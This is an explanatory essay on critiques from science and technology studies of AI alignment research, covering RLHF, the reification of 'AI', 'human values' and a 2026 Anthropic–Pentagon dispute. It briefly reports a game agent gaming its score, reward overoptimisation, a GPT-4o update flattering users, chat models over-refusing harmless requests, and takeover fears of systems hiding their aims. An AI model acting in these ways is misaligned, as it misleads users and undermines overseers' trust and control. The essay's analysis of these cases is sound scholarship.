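# Does AI alignment set humans against machines? Critiques from science and technology studies, and the replies

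## What alignment research is, and the charge that it sets humans against machines

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. The phrase came into use around 2016 among researchers who worried about highly advanced systems that did not yet exist, and it now also covers much of the everyday work of training chatbots. Critics, many of them in science and technology studies, object that the phrase assumes a single artificial being and a single humanity that must be brought into agreement, when neither exists. Some alignment researchers reply that they never made this assumption, and others that the danger they have in mind does not depend on it.

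### What alignment researchers try to do

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), by a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides alignment research into two parts. The technical part is to work out how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is to decide which values those should be, and who has the right to choose them. One of Gabriel's examples of technical failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Developers trained an agent (a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal) to get the highest score it could, assuming that a high score would mean winning. The agent went in circles, scoring very well but never finishing the race. This is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

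Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error against a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a score for a helpful answer to a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead bases the reward on what people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of web text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

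The InstructGPT researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

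The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training sets these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability, with equal scores giving a probability of one half. In the last step, most developers subtract a penalty, so that the language model maximises r − λD, where D measures how far its outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalised.

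Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) explains that when developers train too hard against the reward model, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users to an extreme degree. When one user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", it answered, "You're stepping into something very big". Lambert treats the episode as misalignment, and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to accuracy. Raters like agreement, so the reward model scores it highly and training makes the language model produce more of it. On this explanation the unwanted aim came from human judgements,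 which bears on the critics' question of where "the AI" ends and people begin.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguished three meanings of "alignment" within machine learning. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the tasks people give it, and InstructGPT is an example of this work. Others call a system misaligned when its use creates or worsens bad social trends such as polarisation, and they want to align the system together with its social setting. Researchers in the oldest strand, which is about takeover, fear that future systems smarter than people will pursue objectives of their own and hide them until nobody can interfere. Jha and colleagues describe the assumed relation between humans and such systems as "adversarial". These aims can conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes up fewer facts, while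 one worried about takeover may object that the model has become more competent without becoming any safer. The critics' charge therefore fits the work on takeover best and hardly applies to researchers who already study systems in their social setting.

AI systems have changed a lot since InstructGPT. In late 2026, a few companies train the strongest base models, the large models that many products and other models are built on. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Many more firms build products than train base models, and according to Lambert, a substantial amount of the tuning for applications starts from models that have already been through RLHF. A chat product may also include separate filters that screen what users type and the main model's output. The word "agent" now usually means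 a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Agents work alone or in teams, passing tasks to one another. A person who says "the AI" may mean the base model, the product, one running agent or a team of agents.

### Science and technology studies, and two of its terms

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make, use and give meaning to science and technology. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *What is STS?* describes two streams of research. One examines science and technology as social institutions with their own commitments and habits, including what makes a scientific fact credible. The other examines risks, benefits and control, including who should take part in decisions about technology and how societies should set safety standards. Both apply to alignment research, which is a young scientific community with its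 own habits and also a proposal for controlling a technology.

Reification means treating a label for many practices and devices as if it named one thing. The standard example is intelligence testing, which The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026), an essay critical of AI laboratories, retells from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Early twentieth-century psychologists used statistics to reduce the correlations among many measurements to a single number, which they called g. They then took g to be a real thing in people that explained the scores. The essay makes the same complaint against researchers who look for patterns in a language model's internal calculations and label them as the model's concepts. The complaint is easy to make, because almost any general noun reifies something, including "the economy" and "society". It counts against alignment research only if critics can show that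 the noun led somebody to reason badly.

In ordinary speech, infrastructure means pipes, cables and rails. Star and Ruhleder (1996), who had studied a software system for about 1,400 biologists, argued in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that it is better understood as a relation between a technology and what people do with it. For example, the water system is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing being worked on. Infrastructure sits inside other arrangements and builds on what is already there, and most people notice it only when it breaks. The infrastructural view of AI treats AI as many connected systems that other activities depend on, including the data, hardware, workers, owners and rules of those systems.

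### The charge in five steps

No single critic makes the whole argument. Put together from several of them, it runs as follows.

1. Alignment writing treats AI as one thing.
2. It places that thing outside human society.
3. It treats "human values" as one thing, on the other side.
4. It defines success as bringing the first into step with the second.
5. It thereby creates an opposition that the world does not contain.

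In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says people apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or produce text, and that the shared name suggests a single flexible learner when there are many separate systems. In an earlier essay, *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) examines how this habit took hold. Some of the systems on Bender's list have begun to merge, since one language model can now translate, write code and interpret images. Members of the AI Objectives Institute, who are much closer to alignment research, make a related complaint in *the problem with the word alignment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They object to talk of a single "Alignment Problem" because it treats distinct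 technical and social problems as one.

STS scholars say that talk of autonomy places AI outside society. 4S's *Autonomous systems and their attachments* (2023), a call for contributions from the Society for Social Studies of Science, contrasts questions about superintelligence or whom a self-driving car should kill with questions about what the technology is attached to, such as who pays for its infrastructure and how the world might have to change to accommodate robots. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Artificial intelligence*, drawing on Suchman's earlier work, observes that a robot seems to walk about and decide for itself, but seeing it in storage or under repair reveals how much labour and supporting equipment it needs.

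More authors argue for the step about human values than for any other. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the alignment agenda centres on the idea of a hidden goal for humanity, which AI must help people discover and achieve. The purest form of this idea is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The paper objects that people live by the full, particular morality of their own culture and do not easily notice which parts of it outsiders share, so a morality that could please everyone would have to be very thin. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that the phrase "human values" blurs technical questions about how a system behaves with disputes over whose values count. *Culture in the Code* (2026) adds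 an anthropologist's doubt about method. The meaning of a gift or a vote is not visible in the act itself, so anyone who infers values from behaviour is working from a thin description. This doubt applies directly to RLHF, where a contractor's ranking records which answer the contractor preferred but not why.

The definition of success follows from the word "alignment" itself. Jha and colleagues point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so every use of the word needs something to align and something to align it to. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) describes how technical work usually aligns a system to the idealised values of many individuals added together. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects perfect convergence between human and machine values as the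 goal. It calls for systems that people can correct and contest as their idea of "our values" changes. It also places AI among networks of labour, data extraction and environmental impact, a description that already puts people on both sides of the relation.

The last step is the claim that alignment research rests on a false dialectic. A dialectic here is a conflict between two opposed sides that drives towards some resolution, and it is false when the sides were never separate. Traffic, for example, consists of drivers, together with roads, signals and office hours, yet drivers complain about it as if it were an outside force that gets in their way. Researchers trying to bring traffic into line with drivers' wishes would look for remedies in the wrong place if they forgot what traffic consists of.

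The comparison also exposes a gap in the argument. Traffic is made of drivers but still does things that no driver wants. Similarly, people wrote the boat-racing game, chose the reward and ran the training, yet the agent went round in circles. Even if AI is entirely human, it may not do what any human intends. The first four steps describe how people write, but the fifth is a claim about the world. To reach it, the critics need a further premise that AI systems have no aims or effects separate enough from people's to deserve treatment as another side. Much of the dispute is about that premise.

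The critics disagree with one another. Bender argues that computer scientists and companies oversell what they build, and that the name "AI" helps them do it. The design theorist Benjamin Bratton treats machine intelligence as real. In a 2023 lecture published by Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computation, he calls alignment necessary but insufficient and rejects the view that AI merely reflects society. The critics also disagree about the remedy. The AI Objectives Institute authors are looking for other concepts to replace "alignment", whereas *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* keeps the word and treats alignment as mainly a matter of governance. Accepting one of these authors' views therefore does not mean accepting the five steps.

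### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge contains three claims, and a good case for one of them does little for the others.

The claim that alignment researchers write in this way is about their texts and working habits. A few quotations cannot settle it, because the well-known papers contain evidence for both sides. When Gabriel sorts the possible goals of alignment, he concentrates on cases of one person and one agent, which is close to the pairing the critics describe. Yet he also holds that the central challenge for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true ones. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". A systematic sample of alignment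 papers, sorted by the kind of alignment they pursue, would help, as would fieldwork that compares what researchers write with what they do day to day. Studies of public talk are weaker evidence. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines the statements of influential technology commentators, who may well speak of AI more grandly than the people who train it.

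Even if the field does write like this, the wording might have no effect, just as astronomers say "sunrise" without believing that the sun circles the earth. Showing an effect requires comparisons. Experimenters can give some readers a text that describes AI as one being and others a text that describes many systems, then ask both groups about risk, blame or regulation. Since language models learn from text, experimenters can also train models on different descriptions of AI and compare how they behave. The history of policy and funding is also relevant, but it is harder to interpret because nobody can observe the same years with a different vocabulary. If the picture of AI as a single opponent did have an effect, and led governments to prepare for a real danger, its defenders could count that in its favour.

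The remaining claim, that an infrastructural view would serve better, depends on what AI systems are like and on which remedies work. The evidence includes how many distinct models are in use, how much they share, and how far agents act without people, as well as how well each view explains the same failure. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer process, apparently because of the word. Lambert, a specialist in RLHF, thinks it inaccurate to blame such failures on the training method alone, and also points to the guidelines developers used to choose their data and the standing instructions they gave the finished model. This is already an infrastructural diagnosis. The older view works better for the boat race, since the reward explains the circling and a list of owners and data centres would add nothing. The hardest test for the infrastructural view is a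 capable system that conceals its aims from the people around it, the case that worries takeover researchers most, because the critics would have to say what an overseer using their view should look for.

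## Arguments from theory: do "AI" and "human values" each name one thing?

As part of their case against alignment research, critics say that the term "AI" lumps together devices and practices with little in common, and that "human values" lumps together people who disagree. The two complaints come mostly from different authors, and a reader can accept either without the other.

### How a label turns into a thing

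Suchman observes that people argue publicly about whether AI is intelligent, whether it will destroy jobs and whether governments should restrain it, but hardly anyone questions whether there is a single thing called AI. In her commentary, she asks how that assumption became so uncontroversial.

Part of Suchman's answer is that "AI" has a modest meaning that most people don't have in mind. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes on his website about learning, she treats it as a label for the currently dominant computing techniques, which extract correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback. In this sense "AI" names a family of methods, as "surgery" does, rather than an agent with aims. In public use, however, the word seems to refer to something specific while escaping definition. Suchman calls this "strategic vagueness" and says that it serves the people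 who promote AI. Journalists, officials and members of the public who are unsure what AI is assume that somebody else knows. An engineer could tell them what a particular program does, but that wouldn't explain what "AI" refers to, so the assumption survives.

Suchman argues that treating AI as a single, stable thing makes further investment in its techniques possible, and large budgets in turn give officials reason to believe that such a thing exists. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues likewise treat AI as a "mobilising political concept".

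Suchman calls this process "hardening of the categories", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher of science Helen Verran. A category usually begins as a rough way of sorting things for some purpose. It hardens when people forget the purpose and take the boundaries for features of the world. Suchman thinks this has happened to the category "AI", and that hardening categories is also central to how AI techniques work. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that researchers used to train image-recognition systems, illustrates the second point. *Culture in the Code* recounts the researcher Kate Crawford's finding that ImageNet's "person" category had 2,833 subcategories, and that a photograph of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic". A system trained on such labels will reproduce somebody's passing judgement as if it were a fact about the picture.

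Suchman's argument also applies to AI's critics. When two speakers debate whether AI will free workers or replace them, both assume that AI exists and that it acts, and the audience may leave surer of that than of anything either speaker said. Suchman concludes that critics who don't challenge this picture of AI risk helping to reproduce it. She does not deny that the techniques exist or that they are spreading, but she advises looking at where particular ones are used, whose interests they serve and what they do. Someone who followed this advice would write about one insurer's program for scoring claims, and the people whose claims it rejects, rather than about "AI in healthcare".

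The claim about critics is causal, and a five-page commentary can only make it plausible. Some cases point the other way, because a broad label can gather support for narrow measures. "Pollution" lumps together thousands of substances from unrelated sources, yet the word arguably helped campaigners get laws passed that regulated the substances one by one. It is also doubtful how much of the vagueness is strategic, since "medicine" and "software" are just as hard to define and nobody planned that. The rest of Suchman's argument does not depend on the vagueness being strategic, because officials may misjudge what they are paying for whether or not anyone meant them to.

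### "AI" as one of the things computers do

Milton Mueller, who studies the politics and economics of communication at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also wants to be rid of the noun, but for a different reason. Suchman thinks it hides many small things. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that it hides one large one, which he calls the digital ecosystem. He divides the ecosystem into four parts:

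- computing devices
- digital networks
- digitised data
- software

A chatbot needs chips in a data centre, a network to carry the question and the answer, a great deal of text to learn from, and the programs that train and run the model. Mueller argues that progress in AI has depended on improvements in all of these. In the abstract of his later article, as reprinted by The Living Library, he describes AI as a general function of distributed computing (many connected machines working together) that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s.

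Mueller uses search engines as one example in *Why Regulating AI Misses the Point*, an interview on the podcast AI lab TL;DR. He recalls that in the 1990s they sent out automatic programs to scan websites, which he counts as an early form of AI. By 1995 people had noticed that some of what they found online was untrue, and they soon complained that search results were biased. People now make the same complaints about AI. Mueller infers that language models did not cause these problems, which developed along with the digital ecosystem.

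He concludes that anyone who wants to control in advance what AI can do will have to control data, chips, networks and software together, which he says amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He would instead regulate particular uses. If the police misuse facial recognition, for instance, he would regulate police practice and not the technology.

Mueller also suggests testing any claim that AI is causing a problem by replacing "AI" with "computing" and seeing whether the claim makes just as much sense. For misinformation, it more or less does. For the boat-racing agent that circled for points, the new claim would be true but useless, because the agent circled as a result of learning to maximise a score, which most computing does not involve. The test shows that AI belongs to a larger class, but the narrower term can still be useful, just as "poison" is useful even though every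 poison is a chemical.

His proposal to regulate uses has a similar limit. It works for police cameras because everyone knows who is using them and for what. But when a base model finishes training, its developer does not know most of its uses, and any flaws from training are present before anyone applies it. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* attributes fears about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly capable as a person, to three connected fallacies. But the worry about flaws in a base model applies to any component with many uses, even if it is not generally intelligent.

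Suchman and Mueller also agree only in part. Mueller replaces "AI" with a "globally integrated" digital ecosystem, another singular term that covers even more. By Suchman's standards, "the digital ecosystem" would need questioning too.

### Where the number of AIs matters

Alignment researchers have a simple reply to both, which is that a singular noun can stand for a kind of thing. Someone who says that the mosquito carries malaria is talking about a kind of insect, not a single insect. Similarly, the claim that any system trained in a certain way tends to behave in a certain way does not imply that there is only one system. Gabriel writes about AI in these general terms, treating it as a property that people attribute to computer systems and referring throughout to "artificial agents" in the plural.

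The reply is sound for arguments that still work when "AI" is replaced with "AI systems", but Suchman's complaint has force against arguments whose conclusion depends on the number of systems. The claim that training a model too hard against an approximate reward raises its scores while making its answers worse applies just as well to many models. The argument that AI will end up controlling the economy, because it will be more capable than humanity and will act on its own aims, is different. Rival firms own the many AI systems, whose aims may conflict. Using the singular assumes that these systems would act together, which is what the argument has to establish. Takeover researchers can argue that one system might be far ahead of the rest, that systems with similar training might share aims, or that different systems might find it worthwhile to cooperate. Each of these could be true, but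 each needs its own evidence.

Sometimes it is accurate to speak of "AI" as one thing. Suppose that a hundred firms each sell a product built on a language model, and that any given model has a 1 per cent chance of containing some dangerous flaw. If every firm trains its own model and the flaws are independent, the expected number of flawed products is one, and the chance that all hundred are flawed is practically zero. If all the firms build on the same base model and their products inherit any flaw in it, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no product has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that every product has it. For this purpose the hundred products are one AI, and a regulator who treated them as separate systems would badly misjudge the danger.

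The firms in this example share a set of trained numbers, but they may give the model different instructions and tools, and its copies may work for people who are competing with each other. It therefore makes sense to speak of one AI when discussing a defect the copies share, but much less sense to speak of one AI with a single plan. How many products actually share a model is a fact about the market that can't be inferred from grammar.

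### Two kinds of norm inside a language model

"Human values" is plural but can still name a single target that a system either hits or misses. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) examine how the word "alignment" came to have this ethical meaning. They find four senses of it in work on large language models. The most technical comes from sequence modelling, as when a translation program matches words in one language to words in another. The second is people's ethical judgement of a trained model's outputs, and the third is further training that brings in values from outside to manage undesired behaviour. The fourth appears in discussions of existential risk, where alignment is something the future of humanity may depend on. Because the word shifts between these senses, the ordinary work of adjusting a chatbot takes on the seriousness of existential risk.

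They then describe alignment as a bridge between two sorts of norm. A model trained only to predict text contains what they call an "is" normativity, made of the statistical patterns in its data. If most sentences in the data that mention a nurse go on to say "she", the model will continue a new sentence that way. These patterns are a norm in the sense that they set what counts as normal. Developers then add an "ought" normativity when they train the model away from outputs they consider undesirable.

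The account makes it hard to say where the human side begins. People wrote the text from which the "is" comes, and other people, mainly developers and the raters they hire, supply the "ought". A developer who corrects the nurse sentence is correcting a habit of many writers. The disagreement involves a model, but it is between what some people wrote and what others want a product to say. Schwerzmann and Campolo do not say this, but it seems to follow from their analysis.

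Their own conclusion is that the ethics of alignment is mainly concerned with controlling unintended behaviour, and that this concern weakens people's capacity to make more substantive moral judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI. It isn't obvious that working on control must have this effect. Engineers work on car brakes, and towns still argue about speed limits and whether to let cars into the centre. The worry is more convincing if it is about attention. If the same few companies employ most of the people who think about a model's values, and those people think mainly about unwanted outputs, nobody may be working on whether to deploy the model in schools at all.

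Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, draw on the study of language to identify a similar gap between statistical and social norms. They treat alignment as a way of regulating how people and machines speak. Early chatbots that made racist or intrusive remarks were correctly following the statistics of their data, but the public saw the remarks as a malfunction. RLHF adjusts the model a second time, using the judgements of contract workers and users, so the finished model contains at least two competing standards of what is normal.

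Linguists were arguing about how statistics relate to rules long before chatbots existed. Hristova and colleagues revisit the Moscow School, a group of Soviet linguists and mathematicians formed in 1956, whose work included machine translation. They also discuss Lev Zinder, who observed that some words are likely to occur together because of grammar and others because of meaning, as in "red flag" or "starry night". These linguists held that the underlying rules of a language limit which combinations can occur, and that researchers can work back from the combinations to the rules. A language model learns only from the combinations. It may learn something like rules from them, but Hristova and colleagues point out that these need not match the ones people use, and that anyone who wants to correct the model can only adjust its probabilities.

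To see which norms a finished model applies, the researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* and asked it to "redact" the text under the rules originally assigned to it. They then asked for a list of changes and repeated the request on each new version. "Buck Mulligan" became "Person A", then "Entity A", "Entity", "Being" and finally "[Entity]". A Latin phrase from the Mass became "[Quote]". By the end, somebody "emanated from a location". When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the result read like literary fiction again, it produced a pirate story, then fantasy and ghost stories.

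Hristova and colleagues interpret this as the model reducing a text to a bare outline and then filling it in with genres common on the internet. The evidence for the first step is weak, because "redact" normally means removing names and sensitive details, and ChatGPT gave "sensitive information" as its reason for the first changes. The researchers deliberately left the word unexplained, to imitate casual use, and repeated the request after every round, so the model kept removing details until hardly any were left. Comparing the results with those for "edit" or "correct" would have shown how much came from that one word. The pirates are better evidence for the second step, since nothing in the request called for them.

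Their observations about users do not depend on the experiment. People who wanted better answers from ChatGPT began to write prompts that looked like computer code. One prompt, called QuickSilver OS, describes the model as an operating system with apps and shortcut commands. Hristova and colleagues cite research suggesting that such prompts do not work significantly better than ordinary language. The users were adapting their language to an imagined machine and gaining little by it. Hristova and colleagues call alignment "dialectical" because people adjust to models while developers adjust models to people. This helps the critics less than it might seem to, because the critics argue that alignment research sets up a false opposition between two sides that never existed, whereas Hristova and colleagues describe a real exchange in which users and models both change.

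### What a ranking leaves out

Anthropological critics go further and doubt that values are something a developer could collect at all. Sonja Schmer-Galunder's *Culture in the Code* attributes three assumptions to current alignment work: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a value defined precisely enough makes a good target for optimisation.

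The article uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to argue against inferring values from behaviour. A twitch, a wink and a parody of a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the people and the situation can tell them apart. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali, where men staked a large part of a year's income at even odds on a visibly outmatched bird. An observer who inferred values from the bets would conclude that the men were bad at judging odds. Geertz found that the bets expressed loyalty to allies and saved face, and that the money was secondary.

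Putting different goods on one numerical scale causes further problems. The article's examples include friendship and gifts. Nobody can replace a friend with another equally useful person. A gift depends partly on the delay before the recipient gives something back, because someone who pays for a present on the spot turns it into a purchase. A measure that leaves out the delay is therefore not a measure of gift-giving.

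The objection to optimisation is that many values have a right amount. Courage is a fitting response to danger, and a system that maximised risk-taking would not produce more courage. Schmer-Galunder compares the result of such optimisation with the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany, which planted timber trees in straight lines and cleared away everything else. Yields rose and the method spread around the world, but the soil deteriorated and the forests began to die, and no one saw the damage for several generations.

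Parts of this argument are right, at least about RLHF. For example, a reward model can erase disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters compare three answers to a question about eating meat. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is the voting paradox Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The reward model has to give each answer a single score, and no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit to these rankings gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference, even though their views are firm and incompatible.

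Other parts of the argument are less secure. A language model learns about people from more than rankings. It has usually also been trained on a great many novels, histories, letters and sermons, which are full of the context that rankings lack, so it is fairer to call the training signal thin than the whole model. The alternative is also slow. Anthropologists spend one to three years on fieldwork, which the article itself calls impractical here. In the meantime, a deployed chatbot has to answer when a user asks whether to lend money to a cousin. If developers decline to formalise any values, it will answer according to whatever its data made likely, and that is just as much a choice about values.

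### Fair principles and social roles

Alignment theorists had made some of these points themselves. Gabriel considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and works out what reward would explain it. He objects that somebody must still decide whom the system should watch, and whether to include people who behave badly. He also draws on the distinction between facts and values, arguing that people can be mistaken about what is right, so no amount of data about what they choose or believe can show what a system ought to do. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025), a machine-learning paper, also rejects drawing norms from observed human behaviour. The belief that developers can read values off behaviour therefore poorly describes what alignment theorists think, even if it fits some of what engineers do.

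Gabriel also anticipates the complaint about optimisation. He doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later, because the method may favour some moralities over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise happiness. It is less clear how to build a system this way that respects rights, which forbid some acts however large the benefit. One technical response he mentions is the quantilizer, a design that makes a system indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes, so that it does not pursue the very best one regardless of the harm.

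Gabriel's main reply to the charge about "human values" is to search for fair principles, which does not require everyone to hold the same values. For example, people who disagree about religion can still agree on a rule of toleration. He explores three ways of finding such principles. The first is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, with human rights as a candidate. The second uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance and asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The third combines people's actual views by voting or a similar rule.

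Gabriel's proposal to choose principles through a fair procedure answers anyone who thinks that alignment must impose one true morality. At the same time, it abandons the idea that human values are a single thing to be discovered. But people disagree about procedures too, and the three that Gabriel considers could easily yield different principles for the same system. A majority might vote for surveillance that nobody would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Someone has to pick the procedure, and at present that tends to be the developer. Critics can fairly say that this replaces a dispute over values with a dispute over procedures. Gabriel can answer that every constitution has had the same difficulty and that some have worked despite it.

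Alignment researchers Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) adopt much of the anthropologists' argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent human values, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences, and that AI systems should therefore follow the preferences of one or more people. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) traces the link between satisfying preferences and doing good to several disciplines, including economics. It also notes that some of the preferences developers now use come from other language models, so even the human side of the comparison is partly synthetic in those cases.

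Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of the values behind them, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. For example, many pupils would prefer a mathematics tutor that did their homework, and raters drawn from those pupils would reward it for doing so, but the role of a tutor, as teachers, parents and most pupils understand it, forbids this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues envisage many different AI systems serving people with different ends, under standards that limit harm and benefit all sides, so neither "AI" nor "human values" has to name one thing.

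The proposal works best for roles that already exist, such as tutor and accountant, because people have argued for centuries about what those roles owe to whom. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, a new role with few settled standards. It also requires the people with a stake in a role to agree.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the values of Claude

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government did not agree on military uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government regards as a danger to its security, and Anthropic went to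 court.

The courts have also disagreed. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the government made parallel designations under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

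This dispute is hard to describe as one between AI and human values. Officials who think an elected government should decide how its army fights are defending a human value, and so are company staff who do not want to help build a system of mass surveillance. The Americans whom such a system would watch also have an interest, but they had no part in the dispute. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk and the main staff drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan discuss the dispute as a question of which people should be in charge. Claude is not a party to the case. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and so treated Claude as a means by which a company might act.

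Some of the theorists' remedies suit this dispute better than others. Mueller would presumably regulate the conduct. A law against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whatever software it bought, and half of the dispute would then have little to do with Claude, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass it. Gabriel's question of who has the right to choose a system's principles is the one in dispute, and the courts have not answered it because they were ruling on national security and free speech. Negotiated standards for the role of a military assistant would be welcome, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal needs a fallback in case negotiations break down.

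The case also gives some support to talking about a model in the singular. A limit that Anthropic trains into a model applies to every customer who uses that model, whereas a contract clause binds only one. This may be part of why each side cared so much about who could set the limits.

Finally, the two sides disagreed about what to align Claude with, but both needed the alignment to work. If they had agreed to ban mass surveillance, someone would still have had to make Claude recognise surveillance when an officer split it into many innocent-looking searches, and check that it did not refuse legitimate ones. If the government had got everything it asked for, its officers would still have needed a model that carried out their orders as they meant them, rather than as a badly chosen reward had taught it to.

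## Arguments from theory: does AI stand outside human society?

The Pentagon and Anthropic both treated Claude as something a company or government could direct. Takeover researchers fear a future system that nobody can direct, and many of their critics think this fear depends on picturing AI as arriving from outside human society. Several theorists have tried to explain what is wrong with that picture, but they contradict one another, and alignment researchers have answers to most of them.

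### Who draws the line between humans and machines

STS scholars questioned the division between humans and machines long before the debate over AI alignment. Donna Haraway's 1980s "Cyborg Manifesto" used the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine, to argue that the old boundary no longer described how people live. Suchman's *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* treats the boundary as one that people draw by how they build, describe and use machines, and could draw elsewhere. A pacemaker, for instance, is hospital equipment until it becomes part of a patient in surgery.

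In *Exploring the Boundaries of Humans and Machines*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Forlano asks who gets to decide where the line between the two goes. She argues that AI research inherited a narrow idea of the human as a rational, self-sufficient individual, usually white, male and able-bodied, and that "human-centred" design leaves this idea in place. But she also reports objections to Haraway from disability scholars. Alison Kafer points out that breaking down the line between body and machine means something different to people who have suffered forced medical experiments. Some of the writers Forlano discusses would therefore rather widen the category "human" than give it up.

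A boundary is not arbitrary just because people drew it. Doctors decide which reading counts as high blood pressure, but high blood pressure still damages arteries. To object to a particular boundary, a critic has to show what goes wrong when people rely on it.

*Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2020) criticises "human supremacy", the view that public policy should systematically put human interests ahead of all others. Estrada took the term from animal advocates, who chose it for its echo of white supremacy. His main example is the work of Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist who wrote a paper titled "Robots should be slaves" and later apologised for the framing. Bryson and a co-author had argued that ethics evolved to hold human societies together through empathy, and that people who identify with machines may come to neglect one another. Estrada replies that people identify with sports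 teams and brands without this happening, and that caring about machines need not make people care less about each other.

He worries most about classifying agents by type. Once a rule gives privileges to a type, somebody has to decide who belongs to it, and those who decided who counted as human have often left people out. His best cases involve very simple programs, such as the automated Twitter accounts that human rights activists in Mexico used to get round state censorship. A rule against bots as a type would have silenced the activists too.

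This is a good argument against judging a message by whether a machine posted it. It has less force against researchers who study AI takeover, because they ask what a system could and would do, not what kind of thing it is. A farmer can keep wolves away from sheep without any view on the moral standing of wolves. Estrada wants people to recognise artificial agents as members of the community, which leaves open what those members might do.

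### Large models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues start from the opposite claim, that current AI contains no second party. They call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". In their view, these models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered.

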